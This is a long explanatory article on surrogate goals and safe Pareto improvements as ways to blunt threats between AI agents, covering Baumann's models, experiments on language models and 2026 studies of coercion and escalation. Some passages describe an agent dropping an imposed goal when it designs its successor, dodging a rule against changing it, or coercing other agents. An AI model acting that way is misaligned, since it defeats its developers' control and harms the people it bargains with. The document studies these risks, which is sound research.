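An agent with a useless goal may waste its principal's resources on it. An agent that cared about burned money at all times, for example, might buy fire alarms for strangers. Baumann chose the sphere because platinum spheres of exactly that size don't usually occur by chance, so the agent normally has no reason to act on the goal. He would make them even rarer by specifying a temperature or a complicated shape.

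He considers it more elegant to keep the goal dormant until somebody makes a threat. The agent then minds a sphere only if someone made it to carry out a threat, and doesn't mind one that a jeweller made for a customer.

A dormant goal needs a mechanism that distinguishes threats from trade, which raises the same disputes over the baseline as a threat ban, but mistakes have different consequences. If the agent overlooks a surrogate threat, the threatener gains nothing from it and may return with a default threat. If the agent mistakes a sales offer for a threat, it may pay somebody not to do something harmless.

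The new goal should also be independent of the old ones. "Prevent murder" would be a poor surrogate for an agent that wants to live, because a single death threat would threaten both goals. Even when the two goals are unrelated, a threatener may threaten both at once to put more pressure on the agent. Making the agent care more about the sphere than about its life doesn't rule this out.

Baumann's remedy is a surrogate goal with no upper limit, under which larger spheres are worse. A threatener who wants to make a stronger threat can then threaten to create a larger sphere, and has less reason to add a death threat.

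Baumann also considers a surrogate goal of preventing some outcome that the principal would welcome, so that a threatener would bring about that outcome by carrying out its threat. He calls this version particularly brittle. The goal would have to stay dormant except when the agent is threatened, or the agent would work to prevent good things. The principal would also benefit whenever the agent refused to give in, so it would have a motive to make the agent refuse more often, and threateners would have to guard against this.

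### Why the threatener should neither gain nor lose

Baumann wants a surrogate goal to be as close to threatener-neutral as possible, so that threats stay as attractive as before. A goal that made them less attractive could provoke the same punishment as a refusal commitment, and one that made them more attractive would encourage extortion. In the worked example, a perfectly deflecting surrogate would leave the principal better off unless threats became at least four times as frequent, though the extra payments would still go to the threateners.

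Oesterheld and colleagues point out a practical advantage of neutrality. A principal that uses a surrogate goal doesn't need to estimate how likely others are to make threats or how much they would demand, because a threatener can do with the surrogate whatever it would have done with the original goal. The principal would need those estimates if it instead offered possible threateners a fixed sum to leave its agent alone.

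Neutrality is hard to maintain because costs change. If making the platinum sphere costs 2 today and better mining halves that cost, a surrogate threat brings the threatener 4.5 and attracts more threateners. If the cost rises to 5, the surrogate threat brings only 2.5, and threateners go back to the default threat, which still brings 4. The surrogate could also be more attractive simply because threatening to kill somebody is a crime, while threatening to make a sphere may not be.

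Baumann therefore suggests a rule that picks a different surrogate for each situation, so that threatening the surrogate is always about as attractive as threatening the original goal. Burning money partly achieves this, since the threatener can burn whatever the default threat would have cost. But a default threat may also expose the threatener to prosecution or ruin its reputation, and the agent would have to put a price on those risks. When many agents have surrogate goals, they also need a common standard for choosing them.

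### What the target pays for not knowing the threatener's costs

So far the principal has known that either threat reduces the threatener's payoff by 2. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a threatener usually knows better than anyone else how much a threat would reduce its payoff. The principal may therefore expect a threat against the surrogate goal to reduce the threatener's payoff less than the default threat would, when it would actually reduce it more. In that case, the threatener makes the default threat.

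*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this. It begins with a threatener that knows whether it wants to carry out its threat, perhaps to help its reputation, and a target that doesn't know. The target should concede if the probability that the threatener will carry out the threat, multiplied by the harm, exceeds the demand. With a harm of 30 and a demand of 10, it should concede if that probability is above one third. If the probability is 20%, the target should refuse, although it will then suffer the harm one time in five.

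To find out how a surrogate goal changes the payment that averts a threat, Baumann models the target and the threatener bargaining over that payment, *R*. Let *T* be the harm as the target values it, *C* the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat, and α the credibility of the threat, from 0 to 1. If they fail to agree, the target expects −α*T* and the threatener −α*C*. If they agree, the target gets −*R* and the threatener gets *R*. Compared with no agreement, the target therefore gains α*T* − *R* and the threatener gains α*C* + *R*.

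The Nash bargaining solution picks the payment with the largest product of gains:

(α*T* − *R*) × (α*C* + *R*).

Setting its derivative with respect to *R* to zero gives

(α*T* − *R*) − (α*C* + *R*) = 0,

and so

*R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2.

The target pays more if the harm is larger or the threat more credible, and less if carrying out the threat would be worse for the threatener. With *T* = 30 and *C* = 2, the payment is 14α, so a credibility of α = 5/7 gives the payment of 10 in the worked example. Baumann admits that one can dispute what each side should expect if talks fail, but he is mainly interested in whether each factor raises or lowers the payment.

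Two changes would give the threatener a stronger reason to choose the surrogate, but both increase the target's payment. If the surrogate costs the threatener 1 instead of 2, the payment rises from 10 to about 10.4 at the same credibility. If the surrogate still costs 2 but the agent values it at 33 instead of 30, the payment rises to about 11.1.

*T* must be the harm as the agent values it. A principal that bargained for itself would value the surrogate harm at zero and pay nothing, so no threatener would threaten the surrogate. The principal must therefore leave the bargaining to an agent that actually values the surrogate harm at 30.

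When the threatener has private information about its costs, the principal must decide how much less the surrogate threat should cost than the default threat, without knowing how large a difference is enough. In Baumann's example, the threatener's two costs vary independently, each along a bell curve. To apply this to the worked example, suppose the default threat costs 2 on average, both costs have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threatener always picks the threat that costs it less. As before, half of all threats are refused.

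| Average cost of the surrogate threat | Share of threats deflected | Average harm avoided per threat | Average rise in the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 76% | 11.4 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 92% | 13.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 14.7 | 0.54 |

Even when the two threats cost the same on average, the payment goes up a little, because the threatener can now choose whichever costs less. Without private information, a tiny difference in cost would deflect every threat, but with it, the principal can't have both a high chance of deflection and an arbitrarily small rise in the payment.

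A generous surrogate is easily worth it when the harm is 30. Moving from the third row to the last avoids another 0.9 of harm and adds 0.17 to the payment. If the harm were only 3, the same step would avoid about 0.09 and still add 0.17. Baumann concludes that adopting a surrogate goal may sometimes not be worthwhile, but that it plausibly is when the harm is very large. His model has only one threatener, so it leaves out any new threateners attracted by the better terms.

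The threatener may also be unsure how often the agent concedes to surrogate threats. Suppose it knows that the agent concedes to default threats half the time, but thinks the rate for surrogate threats is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. Its expected gain from a surrogate threat would be 1.6 or 6.4, which still averages 4. A threatener that dislikes risk will prefer the default threat.

*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) calculates how much more vulnerable the surrogate goal might have to be than the original for such a threatener to prefer threatening it. In one example, the threatener does very badly if the target turns out to be nearly invulnerable, and it gains little from extra vulnerability beyond a certain point. If it knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is, and the logarithm of the surrogate's vulnerability has a standard deviation of 1, the surrogate has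 to be about 2.7 times as vulnerable on average, which would be a serious loss of bargaining power. Baumann doesn't claim that real threateners are like this, and a threatener that likes risk would prefer the surrogate without any extra vulnerability.

### Would the agent keep its new goal?

Yudkowsky (2017) independently considered a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* and argued that it would not work. He worried about AI outcomes worse than human extinction. An AI that contains a full description of what humans value also contains the information needed to find what they would hate most. A threatener could exploit this, or a hardware error could flip a sign and make the AI pursue the worst outcome instead of the best.

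The patch he examined would make the AI regard a particular meaningless number, written on paper, as the worst thing in the world. If the sign of the AI's goals were flipped, it would cover the universe in such papers, which is no worse than other ways of losing everything. An extortionist would threaten to write the number down.

Yudkowsky objects that the AI would notice that anybody who wrote that number would do so because the AI cares about it. Judged by its new values, the best way to prevent the paper is to stop caring about it, so the AI would leave the goal out when it designed its successor. He calls such a set of goals not reflectively consistent. Baumann adds that an agent that has come to care about platinum spheres might adopt another surrogate goal to protect them.

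In the worked example, the surrogate goal reduces the principal's expected loss to 5, but the agent counts the surrogate harm as 30 and still expects to lose 20 per threat. The agent therefore has as much reason to look for protection as it had before adopting the surrogate goal.

Yudkowsky suggests fixing this by choosing an event that would happen at least once without any threat, unless the agent prevented it. If the agent stopped caring about the event, it would no longer prevent these natural cases. That outcome is bad by its present values, so it has a reason to keep the goal. The event should be easy to prevent, and the goal should be weak enough that the agent devotes few resources to it. This gives up some of the non-interference that Baumann wanted, because the agent now has a small, useless task to do.

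Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes to its goals, for instance by caring about keeping them as they are. He grants that nobody knows quite how to build this, and that a complete ban on changing goals could block improvements the designers haven't thought of yet.

In the discussion under Baumann's post, one commenter doubted that the agent would want to drop the surrogate goal, because threateners might punish it for improving its bargaining position at their expense. The commenter also suggested a simple rule against modifying that goal. A critic replied that the agent would look for the nearest way around the rule. For example, it might change its decision theory so that it no longer gave in to extortion, or end its own existence if it feared the spheres enough. Someone suggested in response choosing a surrogate that would be about as hard for a threatener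 to bring about as the things the agent originally feared most. The agent would then shut itself down under extortion only in roughly those cases where doing so would also have served its real preferences.

Baumann also replies that an updateless agent, which chooses a whole policy in advance, doesn't need a new goal. If the best policy by its original values is to treat threats of making a sphere as seriously as threats of death, it will do so. It will sometimes give in when refusing would do its principal no harm, because its readiness to give in draws threats away from things that matter. Fiona does the opposite when she refuses to pay the blackmailer even though paying looks cheaper. The reply works only if the agent agrees that this is the best policy. An agent that expects threateners to give up when it refuses everything will choose refusal instead.

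Yudkowsky's objection is most serious for an agent that is free to rewrite itself and design its successors. It is weaker when a developer controls the rewriting and the design, and an enforcer can inspect them.

### The same conduct without a new goal

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda separates what the agent wants from how it responds to threats. It calls a policy concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the agent is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat. The agent doesn't have to dislike burned money or platinum spheres. A developer could, for example, have it translate each surrogate threat into the corresponding default threat and respond to that, one of the methods Oesterheld and colleagues tried with language models.

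The definition includes a cost ratio, *r*. The agent concedes to a surrogate threat as often as it would concede to a default threat that is *r* times as costly to carry out. The policy is threatener-neutral when *r* = 1 and gives the threatener a small reason to prefer the surrogate when *r* is slightly above 1.

The more a threatener doubts that the policy is real, the larger the ratio the principal has to offer to compensate it. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is bluffing and will ignore every surrogate threat. It then expects a concession only 47.5% of the time, and its expected payoff from a surrogate threat that costs 2 is 3.7, which is less than the 4 from a default threat. The surrogate threat has to cost less than about 1.43 to be worth more than the default, so *r* has to be at least 1.4.

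Such a policy avoids some of the problems with giving the agent a new goal. An agent that never cared about spheres won't work to prevent them, and won't design a successor that doesn't care about them. But it still has to recognise surrogate threats, and something has to make it follow the policy. An agent that shares its principal's values and considers only the current threat will see that refusing a surrogate threat harms nothing it values. If threateners learn that it refuses for this reason, they will go back to threatening what the principal values.

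## Can current language models be given a surrogate goal?

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can try to give a model a surrogate goal by changing how it responds, since they cannot simply add an entry to a list of goals. Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments of this kind. They wanted a model to be exactly as likely to concede to a threat to burn $100 as to a threat to spend $100 on hurting its user.

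In one scenario, David owns a restaurant and declines to pay for a listing in the online business directory of ScamCo, a company known for fraud. In the default version, ScamCo then threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself, unless he buys the listing. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn that amount of its own money instead. The model must advise David whether to pay. If it recommends paying in 5 out of 20 attempts when ScamCo threatens to spread rumours, it should do so about as often when ScamCo threatens to burn money.

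### Four methods

The simplest method is to prompt the model with written instructions before the scenario. The researchers explained what surrogate goals are for and told the model to treat burned money as seriously as the same sum spent on hurting the user. They added short labelled examples of surrogate threats, ordinary threats and harmless text.

Another method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers recorded how a model answered a default threat, then trained it to give the same answer to the matching surrogate threat. The model might therefore learn to answer a threat to burn money by discussing David's reputation, even though that threat didn't involve his reputation. The method worked surprisingly well, given that such mismatches might confuse the model. The researchers also tried training on answers from GPT-4, a stronger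 model, discarding some to get the right share of concessions, but the weaker model learned better from its own answers.

The third method divides the work into steps:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario so that the threatener makes an ordinary threat at the same cost, and changes nothing else.
3. The model responds to the rewritten scenario, or to the original if it found no surrogate threat.

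The fourth method uses the same steps but gives the rewriting to a model fine-tuned for that task.

Each step runs in a separate context, so the model receives only the text for that step. By step 3, David appears to face ordinary rumours. If the text for that step revealed that ScamCo would only burn its own money, the model might advise him to refuse. Even an explanation of surrogate goals could affect the answer, perhaps by making the model write more like a game theorist. If the first two steps worked perfectly, using separate contexts would guarantee that the model treats both threats alike, which one long chain of reasoning in a single context would not.

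### Models that always refuse, and models that concede to anything

In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to concede to threats. A surrogate goal is trivial to implement in such a model because it already treats surrogate threats and ordinary threats alike, by refusing both. The model behaves like an agent committed to refusing, but its refusal is only a habit, which the researchers changed with a longer prompt. A threatener who can't see a model's instructions therefore has little reason to count on it to refuse.

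Other models, even strong ones, had the opposite problem and often conceded to pointless threats as readily as to default threats. The researchers suspect that their training text contains few really pointless threats. If someone threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread unless they are paid $100, a reader will assume that the target has some reason to fear this.

A model like this is easy to exploit. In the worked example, if a pointless threat worked as often as a default threat but carrying it out lowered the threatener's payoff by only 0.1, the threatener's expected payoff would be 4.95 instead of 4.

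To get usable behaviour, the researchers told the models to maximise the user's expected utility, always concede to highly effective threats and never concede to silly ones. One of their examples of a threat to ignore comes from an agent that will waste its own resources on useless actions unless its demand is met, which is very close to a surrogate threat. The simple prompt combined this example with an instruction to take burned money seriously and a note that the surrogate goal took priority. This conflict may partly explain why the simple prompt did badly. In the three-step method, the model doesn't face the conflict when deciding, provided the rewriting has worked.

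### How well the methods worked

The researchers generated 101 threat scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected most of them by hand. Each scenario had versions with a default threat, a surrogate threat, and an irrelevant threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The irrelevant threat was included to check that the models' answers still depended on what was being threatened. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario.

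With so few samples, chance alone can make a model appear to fail. If a model had a 50% chance of conceding to each threat, the two observed rates would typically differ by about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore squared the observed difference, subtracted the part they expected from chance, and averaged the result over all scenarios.

They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat, to test whether the surrogate goal stayed inactive. In 950 of these the money might burn by accident, and in the other 266 somebody planned to burn it. Finally, they ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness, and checked whether the models still agreed with the same statements about ambition, power and morality.

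| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and default threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | Large drops for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% | None or very small |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model | None or very small |

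Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to default threats almost unchanged, and generally didn't make models more likely to concede to irrelevant ones. The simple prompt did poorly with default threats and had mixed results with irrelevant ones. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's test scores considerably, mostly because the model refused more questions, but didn't lower GPT-4's. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it interferes least with other behaviour. However, they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, so some of the 9% may be due to the model rather than the method.

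Small errors in the match could still matter. If the agent conceded to surrogate threats slightly too rarely, the principal would have to let the threatener burn less, as with a suspected bluff. If it conceded slightly too often, say 53% of the time instead of 50% in the worked example, a surrogate threat would give the threatener about 4.4, and threats would become more attractive. A threatener would need several thousand trials of each threat to reliably detect a difference of three percentage points, but anyone with a copy of the model could run them.

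### What the experiments leave open

The models were already old when the paper came out. The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before publication, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from the same period. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite surrogate threats, so the three-step method produced valid answers from it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes in detecting and rewriting threats. It might also be better at detecting that a rewritten scenario is artificial, which the experiments didn't test.

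The models could only concede or refuse. A real restaurant owner could also call the police or counter the rumours with advertisements. It is hard to say what would be equivalent to advertising if the threatener were only going to burn money. A default threat may also involve people whom a surrogate threat wouldn't affect. The scenarios avoided these problems because every surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart.

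In step 2, the model also has to estimate what harm the threatener could have done with the money. David's scenario mentions rumours and what they would cost, but other scenarios may not include such hints. If the model overestimates the harm, it will concede too often.

ScamCo's messages were fixed, and no threatener in the experiments could adapt. The results therefore show how well a model can be made to respond the same way to two threats, but not whether ScamCo would choose to burn money. The researchers also prepared versions in which the threatener changes its tone or argues that burned money should matter to the target, but reported no results from them. They suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats and with default threats.

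### How newer models respond to threats

More recent studies show how much the behaviour that a surrogate goal has to reproduce can vary, though they don't test surrogate goals themselves. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents negotiated a meeting time for different users. When the researchers told one agent to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs. When they told it to coerce the other agent and gave it tools for doing so, it succeeded in 53.5%. But 44.7% of the coercive negotiations ended with no meeting at all, which is worse for both users. The 44.7% figure is an upper limit, because these negotiations were limited to 8 turns instead of 12.

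Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most of the failed negotiations. It tended to offer a compromise, while the coercing agent tended to insist on its first choice. The other targets, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 mini, were more likely to give the coercing agent what it wanted. These figures measure the effect of telling an agent to coerce, which differs somewhat from the effect of threats alone, because the agents usually argued their case as well and the two Claude models almost never made threats even when told to. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) also found that models from different developers differ clearly in whether, as managers, they threaten a subordinate that refuses a task.

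Models conceded much less in a military setting. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose accommodation or withdrawal. GPT-5.2 was far more willing to escalate in games with a deadline, and it won 75% of those games but none of its open-ended ones.

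The models were playing national leaders in war games, and they may act differently when managing somebody's business. Still, deflection could prevent the most harm for targets that rarely concede. If the target in the worked example conceded only 10% of the time, it would lose an average of 28 per threat, and a perfect surrogate goal would remove 27 of that. But threateners that knew how rarely the target conceded would make no threats, so the surrogate goal would help mainly against those that misjudge the target or don't mind losing by threatening it.

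The variation between models and settings also gives the three-step method a practical advantage over fine-tuning. Its last step prompts the model for its usual response, so if the developer replaces the model, responses to surrogate threats change along with responses to default threats. A fine-tuned model is trained on recorded answers, so the developer would have to record new ones and train again.

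### Tests of bargaining commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans broader tests in its 2026 agenda. It wants to check whether models, even when a user asks them to, make or recommend commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later, such as an irreversible commitment made without considering safer alternatives. It also wants to check whether models suggest or use a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help. If this second test included threats, it could show whether a threatening model would choose the surrogate threat, which the ScamCo experiments left open.

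Some of the planned tests examine whether a model, given a definition, can tell if a proposal is a safe Pareto improvement, and whether it rejects good proposals because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. The group also wants to know whether models are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute, and whether they look for relevant information before a high-stakes commitment when they have the time and tools. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with plenty of background material, but describe this evidence as anecdotal.

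The tests will start with ordinary chat and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. After that, the group is considering simulated environments, including Project Kahn, Payne's nuclear crisis game. It also wants to see whether simple help, such as explanatory material in the prompt, improves the models' behaviour.

The group plans to share its findings with safety teams at AI companies. It is wary of training models to be cautious about commitments in general, since that could delay useful ones, so it concentrates on clear mistakes. It expects that these mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

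## What do safe Pareto improvements add?

A surrogate goal protects an agent against someone who sets out to threaten it. But two agents can also ruin each other when each thinks it is only asking for its fair share, as the agents committed to the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions did. They could have avoided this by agreeing on what is fair or by predicting each other's demands, but even very capable agents may fail at both.

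A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes such a clash less damaging without settling who is right. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An SPI leaves nobody worse off however the agents would have bargained without it, so they can know it is harmless without predicting the bargaining. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) gave the first formal model of the idea.

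### The Demand Game

In their main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. The commission decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer use these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

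| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, no demand | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, no demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, no demand | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, no demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both commissions raise one. They must then choose whether to demand the desert. Each would like to be the only one to demand it and so get 2, but if both demand it, they fight a war and each loses 3.

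The parliaments could agree that neither country will demand anything, which gives each a payoff of 1. But Aliceland would lose out if its commission would otherwise have won the desert. To decide whether to accept, Aliceland's parliament would have to estimate how the two commissions would play, and it appointed a commission because it couldn't judge this well itself.

The SPI consists of two instructions that both parliaments give. A commission may not raise an army, so it can only send the country's leader to demand the desert or make no demand. It must also treat a clash between two leaders as if it were worth −3 to its country, although it is really worth 1. The commissions then face the same choice as before, with the same numbers:

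| What the commissions would have done | What they do instead | Payoffs they pursue | Countries' real payoffs before | Countries' real payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand with armies | Both demand without armies | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

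Under the SPI, each country gains 4 whenever there would have been a war, and otherwise gets the same payoff as without it. If each commission would have made a demand one time in four, the chance of war was 1 in 16, and the SPI raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If each would have made a demand half the time, the average rises from 0 to 1. The parliaments can accept the SPI without knowing how often the commissions would have made demands.

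The commissions are instructed to count a clash between leaders as −3, although its real value is 1. If they used the real value, demanding would always be better than not demanding, so both would demand every time and each country would get 1. That avoids war, but a country whose commission would have won 2 is worse off. Similarly, an agent with a surrogate goal counts a loss of 30 where its principal loses nothing.

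Neither country can safely disarm alone, because the other could then invade. Each instruction therefore takes effect only if the other parliament has given the matching one. Otherwise the commission raises an army and demands the desert, and the other country can't get a payoff of more than 0. This fallback is itself close to a threat, so a threat ban would need to exempt it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can support any SPI, meaning that no principal gains by switching to a different instruction while the others keep theirs. The proof requires that by default each principal expects at least what it could secure if the others did their worst to it. It also requires that the principals can read each other's instructions and that the instructions are binding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others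 can check only afterwards.

Some SPIs need only one side to change its instructions. In another example, two robots share a resource. The first robot does best by stealing as much as it can, so the second guards the resource tightly, which slows both of them down. If the first robot's owner forbids it to steal, the second no longer needs to guard the resource, and both owners gain. But the robots must also agree on which of two projects to work on, and the ban changes how much each project is worth to the first robot. They might then choose the project that the second owner likes less. To prevent this, the first owner also tells her robot to value the projects as if the stealing and guarding still happened.

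### Why the representatives should play both games alike

The parliaments can be sure of gaining only if a commission without an army demands the desert whenever it would have demanded it with one. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this from two assumptions.

They assume that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and that removing such actions doesn't change what the representatives choose. In the Demand Game, this leaves only the options with an army. Game theorists have rarely questioned this assumption, but it becomes implausible if the representatives can make binding commitments of their own, delegate the choice again or play repeatedly.

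They also assume that representatives play two games alike if the games have the same structure once dominated actions are removed. Two games have the same structure if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. The game with armies and the game with leaders meet this condition, so each old outcome corresponds to one new outcome, as in the table above.

The two assumptions are consistent with each other. Suppose each representative has a table that lists one action for every possible game structure. If it always removes the dominated actions, looks up the structure that remains, and plays the listed action, it satisfies both assumptions.

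Real representatives may respond to more than a game's structure. Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate by using names and context, as when two people who have lost each other in a city both go to its best-known landmark. A commissioner might also be bolder when no soldiers would die, despite being told to count a clash as −3. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the choice belongs in the description of the game. The two games would then no longer count as the same, so the assumption would still hold, but the parliaments might not have an SPI.

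The ScamCo experiments suggest that developers can't take the second assumption for granted with language models. How closely the models' responses to default and surrogate threats matched depended on the method, so developers may have to build in this similarity and test for it.

### How hard SPIs are to find

To find an SPI under these assumptions, one first removes the dominated actions, which is quick. One then matches each remaining action with an action from the original game so that every outcome maps to an outcome at least as good for every player. In the Demand Game there are only 144 ways to do this. If two players had 20 actions each and 10 were left for each player after the first step, there would be more than 10²³.

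Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such an SPI exists is NP-complete, even with two players. A proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The search is still manageable when few actions remain after the first step.

It also becomes easy if the principals can have their representatives play with tokens. The representatives each choose a "demand" or "refrain" token as if armies were at stake, and the principals decide in advance what each pair of tokens leads to. The principals can then keep every outcome that can't be improved and replace only the wasteful ones. For example, two "demand" tokens could lead to both countries keeping their armies at home.

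This method assumes that the replacement doesn't make the other outcomes worse. In the game of Chicken, the driver who doesn't swerve wins admiration for having risked a crash. If the drivers had agreed to replace the crash with a coin toss, not swerving would win less admiration.

The safety requirement also rules out some changes that would benefit both sides on average. In one of the paper's games, the representatives may always reach an outcome that gives one side 4 and the other 0, with each side equally likely to get the 4. Another available outcome would give both sides 3, raising each side's average from 2 to 3. No SPI can achieve this, because the side that would have received 4 would lose 1.

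In threats, too, a safe Pareto improvement can't recover what a target concedes, because that would make the threatener worse off. It can only reduce the loss from a refused threat.

An SPI may increase the threatener's gain. In the worked example, a threatener facing a surrogate goal still loses 2 after each refusal and gains 4 on average. If an SPI also removed that loss, the average gain would rise to 5. The threatener would then also lose nothing by threatening a target that almost never concedes, so an enforcer should want some of the loss to remain.

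### Renegotiation programs

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments adopt an SPI by giving their representatives a different game to play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024), agents instead keep their original plans and add renegotiation, a second chance to reach agreement if those plans conflict.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. Agent A plans to demand a 50% share no matter what. Agent B plans to demand 80% and to set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device. If both agents use renegotiation programs, they do the following instead:

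1. Each agent reads the other's program. If the other doesn't use a renegotiation program, the agent follows its original plan.
2. If both use one, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%.
3. When these demands clash, each agent proposes an alternative to the doomsday device. Here both propose that each side try to take over without using the device.
4. If the proposals match, the agents carry them out. If not, they fall back on their original plans.

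Neither agent has lowered its demand, so neither has lost bargaining power by accepting the procedure. They still end up in a struggle for control, which might be terrible, but both prefer it to doomsday.

A's plan to insist on 50% works like a refusal commitment. Renegotiation reduces A's loss from refusing, but it also reduces B's loss from being refused, so B has less reason to moderate its demand.

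### Simulated conflict

Agents could also agree to replace a real war with a simulated one. They bargain as they otherwise would, and if bargaining fails, they simulate the war and honour the result.

Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia dispute territory worth 100. Aliceland would win a war over it 60% of the time, and each side would lose 30 from fighting, whoever won. A real war would then be worth 30 to Aliceland and 10 to Bobbesia on average. A simulated war would be worth 60 and 40, because neither side would lose anything from fighting.

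The negotiators have to keep treating a breakdown as if each country would lose 30. Otherwise Aliceland would hold out for at least 60, when it would have accepted any share above 30 to avoid a real war, and Bobbesia would hold out for at least 40 instead of 10. The only split both would accept is 60 to 40. Talks would break down more often, and a country that would have negotiated a better share could end up worse off.

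The loser must also have bound itself beforehand to accept the result. If Bobbesia loses the simulation, it gets nothing, but starting a real war would still bring it 10 on average. Both sides must trust the simulation too, which may require them to reveal military strengths and weaknesses they would rather hide. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions and "counting coup" as historical precedents. In counting coup, Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy in battle and getting away. The Center notes that such precedents differ from SPIs in important ways.

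### Which improvement to choose

A conflict can have several SPIs, and the agents may disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They imagine a version of the Demand Game with another way of replacing the war, in which Aliceland peacefully takes the desert. If that were worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, both countries would still prefer it to the war, which gives each of them −3. But Aliceland would favour this version, and Bobbesia would favour the one that gives each of them 1. If each insists on the version it favours, they may end up fighting the war.

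Sometimes an agent can't tell which SPI it prefers. One SPI may help mostly when there would otherwise have been a war, and another mostly when there would have been peace. To choose between them, the agent has to estimate how likely war was, which is the kind of forecast that SPIs were meant to make unnecessary.

An agent can avoid a deadlock by accepting whichever SPI the other side demands, as long as that SPI can't be safely improved further. In the Demand Game, Bobbesia would get 0 instead of −3 even under the SPI that favours Aliceland. But an agent known to accept any such SPI should expect to be offered the one it likes least. In a symmetric game, both sides might instead settle on the symmetric SPI because it stands out.

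In DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper, each agent offers a set of possible improvements instead of insisting on one. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that an agent can safely offer fallback outcomes that leave the other side no better off than if it had conceded everything. The other side then has no reason to provoke a conflict to reach them. Under the paper's assumptions about what agents believe, no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely.

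This guarantee is low, since an agent in a dispute over territory might still get none of it. But it rules out a war that both sides would consider worse than losing all the territory. The group now thinks one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

### Choosing rules for other agents

In the cases so far, the principals have changed the game for their own representatives. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers an outsider who decides which game other agents will play, as an enforcer does when choosing between sets of rules.

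An outsider can struggle to compare games because a game can have several equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose you can have Alice and Bob either play Chicken or receive $5 each. You can't say which is better for them unless you know how they would play Chicken. Designers of auctions and other rules often compare the best equilibria of two games, or the worst ones, but the agents might not play those equilibria.

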